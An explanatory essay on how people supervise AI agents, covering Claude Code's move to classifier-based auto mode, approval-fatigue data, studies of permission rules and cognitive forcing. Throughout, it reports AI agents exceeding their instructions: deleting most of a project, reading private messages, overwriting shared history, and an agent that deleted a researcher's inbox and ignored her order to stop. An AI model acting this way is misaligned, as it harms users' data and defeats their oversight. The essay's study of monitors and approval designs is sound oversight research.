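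In its July release, Anthropic renamed the permission mode that asks about each action from "default" to "Manual". The release notes described this as changing the "default" permission mode to "Manual", which is easy to misread as making manual approval the starting setting, though it already was at the time. Entering "default" in the settings file still selects manual approval, even though sessions no longer start that way. The same release also changed a smaller default. When the agent asks the user a question, the dialogue now waits for an answer unless the user has chosen to let it continue by itself after a delay.

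Anthropic left Enterprise plans and cloud providers on manual approval in August to give administrators time to review the switch to auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This exception ended on 28 September for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's official changelog (2026). Administrators can still set a different default or remove auto mode. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in manual mode, as do unattended scripts that don't specify a mode. Because nobody is there to answer a script's prompts, the harness refuses any action that needs approval and hasn't received it in advance. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default in the other Claude apps.

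Programmers who had already set their own default, including those who had chosen to skip all checks, kept it, although many were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The new default therefore mostly changed the mode for programmers who had never chosen one and so still had approval prompts.

The interface also makes it easier to leave manual mode than to return to it. According to Anthropic, the prompt for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) usually includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. A programmer who keeps manual approval may see that option many times a day. To switch back, she has to know a keyboard shortcut.

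### How the manual default wore away

By the summer of 2026, manual approval was only nominal for many programmers. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic took these figures as evidence that many people had approval fatigue and were clicking through prompts by reflex.

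The approval rate alone doesn't prove that. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of proposals. The 62% figure also combines two very different habits. Clicking "don't ask again" for a project's test command is sensible, but bypass mode turns off nearly every safeguard.

The rules people wrote for themselves are stronger evidence. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect, such as allowing every command that starts with "python". That rule lets the agent run any Python program it writes. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so a programmer who has one gets more of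 the agent's commands checked in auto mode than in manual mode.

Claude Code can study a project and write a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. But the gap also suggests that people will push back when a decision comes up rarely and concerns the agent's goal.

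Practitioners' accounts fit this pattern, with some exceptions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to decide each time, so the old manual default suited a sizeable minority.

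Users who turn off approval prompts sometimes lose files. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files in 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security flaws or demonstrations of them. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge the action (a few reports involved both). One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

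In the 105 cases, the usual failure was that nobody was reviewing the agent's actions at all. Such reports can't show how often manual approval works, because people rarely post about an approval prompt that kept them from losing files. They also can't be used to judge Anthropic's classifier, because the collection ended in the month of the classifier's preview.

### What the testers missed

Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch when they do see the prompt. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

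Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner. Fewer prompts would probably have helped, but not nearly enough to match the classifier, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

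One compromise is to have both a person and a classifier check each command. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would catch 943 of the 1,053, or about 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers had been equally good at catching all the commands, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught 6, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

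One possible reason is that both judge a command mainly from its text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a file called "setup.py", a routine step in installing software. The prompt doesn't show what the file does, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. A second reviewer, like a second pilot, adds little without different information, such as a list of the files the command will change.

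The order of the two checks matters more than their number. Suppose the harness asked the programmer about every command the classifier would block and followed her decision. If she behaved like the testers, she would approve 800 of the 937 and catch only 137, or 13% of all dangerous commands. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because a rare prompt with a warning should get more attention than the routine prompts in the study. Still, letting a person approve commands the classifier blocks can remove far more protection than letting her refuse commands it allows can add.

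### How far the evidence reaches

The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, where a wrong approval could destroy a month's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. If those answers are accurate, programmers should do better than the testers on the sort of command that Anthropic planted. But people tend to overstate their diligence, and they usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. To match the classifier, programmers would have to catch more than six times the share of these commands that the testers caught. I doubt that owning the project would be enough to make that much difference.

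The study also tested only one kind of mistake. Its commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them without knowing what the programmer wanted. Real agents more often go wrong by doing more than they were asked. For its engineering article on auto mode, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. An attentive programmer has an advantage in such cases because she knows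 what she meant, while the classifier has to infer it. The study's planted commands did not test this advantage.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It built the classifier, commissioned the study and sells a product that people use more when it can run for hours without them. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but those customers chose to adopt it and may already have differed from the others. An independent group should repeat the experiment with programmers working on their own code, although none of this shows that the tester figures are wrong, and Anthropic did report the unflattering 17%.

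Evidence from real sessions would resolve some of these objections, but Anthropic's published comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

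Programmers chose auto mode themselves at the time rather than being randomly assigned to it, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where mistakes are worse. The flagging could also distort the percentages. In an invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, because they also picked up attempts that the classifier had blocked, the rate would be 2.4%, even though both modes caused the same amount of harm. The bias could also run the other way, so we can't tell from flagged sessions alone which mode causes less harm overall. The next section covers an experiment with non-programmers that compares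 ways of supervising an agent more directly.

### When manual review would win

For any way of checking an agent's actions, the expected cost is

D × (1 − c) × H + T + B

where D is the number of dangerous actions, c is the catch rate, H is the average harm from a dangerous action that gets through, T is the cost of delay and B is the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions. Manual review wins if its catch rate exceeds the classifier's by more than the extra cost of delay and wrong blocks, divided by D × H. If those costs were equal, a programmer would simply have to beat 89%.

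Careful reading takes time, so manual review must prevent more harm to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous. A programmer whose time costs £60 an hour spends 15 seconds on each prompt, which takes a little over four hours and costs £250. The classifier wrongly blocks about four harmless actions, and each mistake costs £1 while the agent finds another way. Even if the programmer never blocks anything by mistake, manual review costs £246 more than the classifier, before counting any harm.

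| Average harm from a missed action | Catch rate at which manual review breaks even |
|---:|---|
| £1,000 | None, since even a perfect reviewer costs more than she saves |
| £5,000 | 93.9% |
| £20,000 | 90.2% |
| £100,000 | 89.2% |

When the potential harm is below about £2,200, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth the time. As the harm grows, the time matters less and the break-even catch rate falls towards 89%. If the classifier catches only 83%, as it did with the 52 real actions, each rate in the table falls by six percentage points. A reviewer who catches 13.6% is a worse choice than the classifier at every level of harm, and her misses cost more as the harm grows.

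The harm varies widely from case to case, which the average doesn't show. Among the file-damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% described damage that was easy to repair, often with a single command that restored an earlier version. Another 29% described repairs that took substantial effort, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss. The same deletion might take a minute to undo in a project with good backups but destroy several years of photographs in a home directory without them.

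When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had already acknowledged in an engineering article that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The recommendation is easy to reconcile with the tester study if the person reviews a few important actions as well as the classifier doing so, and gives them the attention that hundreds of prompts would have used up.

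Under the same assumptions, reading one prompt costs 25p. If one production change in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier misses 11% of those. If a careful programmer catches half of what it misses, her extra check is worth its cost when a dangerous change causes more than about £4,500 of harm on average. Breaking a company's main database could easily cost more. If she catches only 6 in 116, as the testers did, the harm would have to exceed about £44,000. If one production change in 100 is dangerous, both thresholds are ten times lower.

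Claude Code lets a programmer ask for such checks without returning to manual mode. She can write a rule that always prompts her before particular commands, such as those that deploy code, and leave the classifier to review the rest. She can also tell the agent in conversation to wait for her review before deploying, and the classifier will then block a deployment. But Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so it recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee write a rule blocking the action.

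Another approach is to make mistakes reversible, so that fewer actions need approval beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, because a password leak can't be undone. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the agent treated the harmful changes as part of the task, but the user could still reject them if she noticed them before accepting. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user responses than the usual setup and matched its 99% success rate.

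## An experiment on how non-programmers supervise an AI assistant

Most people who let an AI assistant run their errands will answer its questions about emails, payments and private messages, which they can judge without technical knowledge, and will never read a shell command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising such an assistant in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

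Everyone supervised the assistant through the same simulated day, with no real accounts involved. The assistant sorted an inbox and a calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidied up the travel plans in the evening. It attempted 18 scripted actions. Eleven of them, such as booking a $35 ride for 6 a.m., served the tasks it had been given. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included phoning the airport to confirm the flight and reading the user's private messages.

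The 34 people in the first group had to allow or deny every action. The 44 people in the second group decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged. Yan ran the model once, before the study, and used its answers for everyone. The model let eight actions run and flagged ten, including all seven cases of overreach.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. A standing rule is a permission that covers every future action of one kind. Participants had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information), because Yan preselected nothing. An "ask" rule keeps the manual default, and a "never" rule is a hard stop for the rest of the session. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four kinds and ran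 automatically.

| | Approve everything | Approve flagged actions | Standing rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with flagged actions (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger difference remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It means that about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions per person went through.

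Better blocking did not leave much work unfinished in any group. People who had to approve each action let 94.1% of the required actions run, and those who saw only flagged actions let 96.9% run. Completion also stayed high in the group with standing rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 of its 385 required actions.

The rules saved little time, and the saving could be due to chance. This group spent about 98 seconds each on prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for setting the rules. On a second day with the same rules, they would presumably have needed only 98 seconds, against 142 for people approving everything. Yan expects such savings to build up, and they probably would unless people kept revising their rules.

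### Rules that postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four kinds of action. There were seven overreach actions per participant, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who explicitly approved 133. These made up most of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

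People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among those asked to approve every action and 46% among those who saw only flagged actions. Some approvals were more serious than others, as the two examples from the simulated day show. All 31 people who got a prompt about the call to the airport allowed it, as did 30 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action. Nobody had requested the call, but it seems mostly harmless. Reading private messages is more serious, and 17 of 23 people with an "ask" rule allowed it, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action.

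That comparison is slightly unfair, because the ten people who had ruled out access to private information never saw the prompt, and they may well have been the strictest. But even if all 12 people without an "ask" rule had seen the prompt and refused, the approval rate would still be 17 out of 35, or 49%, against 35%. The same adjustment across all seven actions gives 54% against 40%, so the missing prompts can't account for the whole difference. Yan's data do not show what else contributes to it. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume that the rules will protect them and read each prompt less suspiciously, though nobody has tested this.

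Participants often chose "ask" because the categories were broad, and in three of them a firm rule would sometimes have been wrong.

| Kind of action | People choosing "ask" (of 35) | Required actions | Overreach actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spending money | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Sending or publishing | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Deleting | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Accessing private information | 23 | 0 | 2 |

A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. A "never" rule on private information would not have blocked anything the assistant had to do. Ten people chose "never" for private information and two chose "allow", but 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. But if all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked more overreach actions, 133 of 245 (54%), which is about the same share as the group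 with flagged actions. A product could start with private information set to "never" and let people loosen it, but Yan's set-up screen had no preset rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep such a default.

People with firm views often failed to turn them into matching rules, so breadth is only part of the explanation. Before the simulated day, each participant answered two questions about each kind of action. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "do it automatically" both times or "never" both times, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule, while 10 led to "ask".

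People with an "ask" rule were also sometimes prompted about kinds of actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. This happened in 56 cases of overreach, and people approved the action in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since $12 for travel insurance looks more acceptable than an unspecified "optional add-on". The blocking rate is therefore not quite a catch rate, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant was glad to have it.

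People may find it easier to decide in advance when the question is more specific. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data for particular requests. On average, they chose "always share" for 33.8% of these decisions and "never share" for 10.7%, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again next time. They therefore settled about 44% of the decisions in advance, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The tasks and wording differed too much for a strict comparison, but the direction makes sense, because it is easier to decide whether a music app may know your favourite bands than whether software may "access private information".

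Permission decisions made in advance can still be poor ones, however. When the assistant requested data it didn't need and participants mistakenly thought it necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns a person's permission decisions and makes later ones on their behalf. It predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model would reduce the number of prompts, but it would also reproduce people's oversharing unless something else corrected it.

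### Fewer prompts, no stricter decisions

The group prompted only about flagged actions is a useful test of the idea that people approve carelessly because they see too many prompts. Its members had 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds in the group prompted about every action. Some of the extra time surely reflects harder questions, since the model had already handled the easy ones. Yan had also told them that prompts would appear for actions the assistant was unsure of, so each prompt was a mild warning. Seven of their 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the other group.

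None of this made them stricter. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, nearly six points less than the people with 18 prompts. Yan's other comparisons had margins of about 12 points either way, so this difference could easily be chance, and there's no reason to think the shorter list made people careless. But there's also no sign of the improvement a designer would hope for.

Participants in Yan's experiment saw eighteen prompts in about ten minutes, which is a light load. The professional testers in Anthropic's study of 1,053 people did worst after 50 or more prompts, so Yan's experiment can't show how a year of prompts affects someone's attention. It does suggest that people can approve things they never asked for even when they aren't tired. A fresh, attentive person may approve a lounge pass before an early flight because it sounds helpful.

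The flagging model found every case of overreach, but people let 142 of the 308 flagged overreach actions through. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach. It would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport, and a missed flight costs far more than an unwanted lounge pass. For tasks like these, the main reason to ask a person is to let the useful actions through, but in this experiment asking people gave up nearly half of the protection that automatic blocking would have provided.

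### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, participants rated their sense of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the design for a real assistant. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and none of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. People who had let through 60% of the overreach felt about as much in control as people who had let through 40%.

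Programmers show a similar gap between confidence and results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 attempts, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their confidence was barely higher when they had found the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

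Seeing the agent fail helped participants catch hidden defects, but apparently not for long. When a task with an obvious failure came immediately before one with a hidden defect, participants caught the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for difficulty.

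Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people approve actions more carefully either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who did were no more careful when approving actions. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey can't show that awareness has no effect. Even so, a company that judges a permission screen by how safe, informed or in control its users feel will learn little about what they approve.

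### How much weight the experiment can bear

The groups were small, and the simulated day took participants about 11 minutes. No participant risked losing real money, messages or files. People might refuse more often when the bank account is their own, or less often because a real assistant would have done useful work for weeks before it overstepped.

A more specific worry is that the three groups weren't all recruited in the same way. The website first assigned people to groups at random, but Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring it closer to the size of the others. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Without them the gap is wider, at 25.0 points against the group that approved everything and 19.0 against the group with flagged actions. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, but the original rules group had only 16 people, so the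 intervals are wide.

The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The rules group also answered extra questions and saw a smaller, different selection of prompts.

Most important for the question of defaults, no group had fully automatic action. In the second group, the model flagged every case of overreach, so the assistant never overstepped without a person's consent. The 53.9% describes how people responded to reliable warnings. It doesn't show what would happen if the model missed some cases, or if it blocked actions by itself as Claude Code's classifier does.

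### What the products offer

Standing rules are attractive partly because the alternatives in commercial products are crude. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They found that the products often made users choose between repeatedly approving actions and relying on an AI reviewer they could not inspect or control.

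| Product | What the user could do | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or deny each action that needed permission | Give approval in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Set no permissions for its remote browser | Stop it from opening Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | Switch AI review on or off | Use AI review for some tools only |
| Claude chatbot | Choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Switch off AI approval under "Needs approval" |
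| Claude Cowork | Grant access to a folder | Withdraw it from a session that already had it |

The Claude chatbot's three settings closely resemble "allow", "ask" and "never", but the middle one did not always make Claude ask. Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" and requested a draft. Claude created it without asking for approval, and the browser's log recorded that none was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does no harm until somebody sends it, but a user who picks that setting would expect to be asked. In October, Anthropic announced a switch to automatic review, which at least makes explicit that Claude can act without asking the user.

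Twelve of the 21 research proposals try to spare users work, 11 state their rules in a mathematically precise form, and 12 enforce their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the commercial products handled this better.

Enforcement matters because an agent can ignore a rule that it only reads. In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Software outside the agent has to block the action, so it must know which tools spend money and which delete things. Yan built a program to work this out from each tool's description, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked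 4% of those it shouldn't have. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%, and the user might still approve an action that should be blocked.

Yan suggests that an assistant could propose narrower rules as it works. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to stop asking about messages to that person but keep asking about messages to strangers. For actions that are easy to reverse, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels, much like the veto window suggested for the bargaining game. Yan's experiment didn't include a countdown, so it doesn't show how often people would cancel in time.

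## Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer

Yan's participants saw the assistant's proposal before deciding whether to allow it, and agreeing took one tap. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they agree. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly.

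Order may matter because of anchoring, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes as a tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. Someone who reads the machine's answer, "genuine", before she looks at an invoice may then notice mainly the signs that it is genuine. If she looks at the invoice first, she already has a view when she sees the machine's answer. But her own first answer can also become an anchor, and she may keep it even when the machine correctly disagrees.

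### Five ways to show the same verdict

Suppose the payment assistant also checks invoices for fraud, and it has judged the roofer's £2,400 invoice to be genuine.

| Design | What the account holder sees first | When the verdict appears |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | The invoice, marked "genuine" | Immediately |
| "Are you sure?" box | The invoice, marked "genuine" | Immediately, with an extra box after she taps "Approve" |
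| Own answer first | The invoice alone | After she marks it genuine or suspicious, and she can then change her answer |
| Waiting | The invoice alone | After 30 seconds |
| On request | The invoice and a "Show verdict" button | Only if she taps the button |

The "are you sure?" box adds friction, but it appears after the reviewer has seen the verdict and acted on it, and she can dismiss it without looking at the invoice again. The last three designs show her the invoice before the verdict. Requiring her to answer first is the strictest, because she can't continue without entering a judgement, although she could enter a guess. A wait gives her time to think, but she may spend it looking at something else. The on-request design is a manual default for advice, since she gets none unless she asks, but someone who always taps the button straight away still sees the verdict at once.

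### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the photos. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

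One condition had no AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three conditions, the forcing designs, participants either gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice, or saw the advice only if they asked for it. Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored photos for each.

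| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all photos | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. This only partly solved the problem, because on the same photos people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 49% of the time without any AI. Overall accuracy was no better than with the ordinary designs. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives little reason to choose the strictest.

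Buçinca and colleagues concluded, mainly from correlations, that people liked the most effective designs least. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. But the average ratings were close. Participants rated how much they would like to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex.

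The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who enjoy it less. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into a high and a low half on this trait, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the high half, but only from 3% to 6% in the low half, which could be chance. For the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 percentage points in the high half and 17 in the low half, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the measure.

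People in the high half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while those in the low half showed no such preference. If a company let users switch cognitive forcing off, some of the people it helps most might therefore do so. Effort can also make people hand over the whole decision, as it did in the experiments by Dykstra and colleagues. The meal experiment didn't offer that option.

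### Two kinds of mistake

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy stayed the same, probably because people also made less use of good suggestions. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. Because there were three right suggestions for every wrong one, this small loss cancelled out most of the gain.

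In an invented example, the payment assistant marks 100 invoices as genuine, but 10 of them are fraudulent. The account holder pays 8 of the fraudulent invoices if she sees the assistant's verdict at once, and 5 if she has to judge each invoice first. Judging first also makes her more suspicious of invoices from honest roofers.

| | Verdict at once | Own answer first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent invoices paid (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
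| Genuine invoices refused (of 90) | 4 | 9 |
| Total mistakes | 12 | 14 |

She makes more mistakes when she judges first, but they cost less in total. Say each fraudulent invoice she pays costs £2,400, and each valid one she refuses costs £30 in phone calls and late fees. Judging first stops three more frauds, which saves £7,200, but she also refuses five more valid invoices, which costs £150. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, she should look at the machine's verdict straight away.

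In general, and leaving aside the extra time, cognitive forcing is worthwhile when

w × a × F > (1 − w) × b × R

where w is the share of advice that is wrong, a is the drop in acceptance of wrong advice, b is the drop in acceptance of right advice, F is the cost of following wrong advice and R is the cost of rejecting right advice. In the example, a is 30 percentage points (from 8 in 10 to 5 in 10) and b is about 5.6 points (5 in 90). With equal costs, forcing reduces the total harm only if more than about 16% of the advice is wrong. With the costs above, one wrong verdict in about 430 is enough.

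So the same design can be sensible for large payments and a nuisance for small ones. It also becomes harder to justify as the advice improves, unless the remaining mistakes are very expensive. This assumes that the account holder can recognise some of the fraudulent invoices on her own. If she can't, a is close to zero and making her answer first only wastes her time.

### When clinicians answer first

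So far, experiments that compare answering before and after seeing the machine's answer give little support for the idea that clinicians benefit more from answering first than people guessing at carbohydrates do. One might expect a larger benefit for clinicians because they have more expertise.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged it with a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher.

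Comparing findings just below and just above the threshold shows the effect of anchoring, because findings that score 58% and 61% have nearly the same score, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who gave their own answer first reported 25% and 40%. The increase was about twice as large when the triangle was there from the start.

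Whether radiologists answered before or after seeing the AI's flag mattered most for findings that didn't need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have checked carefully for critical findings regardless of the flag. If so, requiring them to answer first helps least with the findings where mistakes are most serious.

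For findings on which experts usually agree, the results show the trade-off directly.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, either difference could be chance. Even if both are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of these findings, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The radiologists who answered first changed their answer in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so they lost much of the benefit of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

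Answering first didn't slow them down, and both groups spent a little over three minutes per X-ray on average. It may add more time in other settings. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* is a meta-analysis of studies in which radiologists look for lung nodules on CT scans. It estimates that reading first and then checking the computer's marks adds 78 seconds per case, while seeing the marks from the start saves 11 seconds. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

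Written cases gave a similar result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through up to six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the second group's 75% before seeing any advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone had the highest average score, so doctors lost little by relying on it.

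The order may have affected the AI as well as the doctors. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A model influenced by the doctor's answer is less likely to correct the doctor's mistakes. A designer could avoid this by withholding the person's answer until the model has produced its own.

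### When the adviser breaks down

When an AI adviser is accurate, making people decide first can prevent few mistakes, so a fairer test would include an adviser that has gone badly wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 48 doctors and final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

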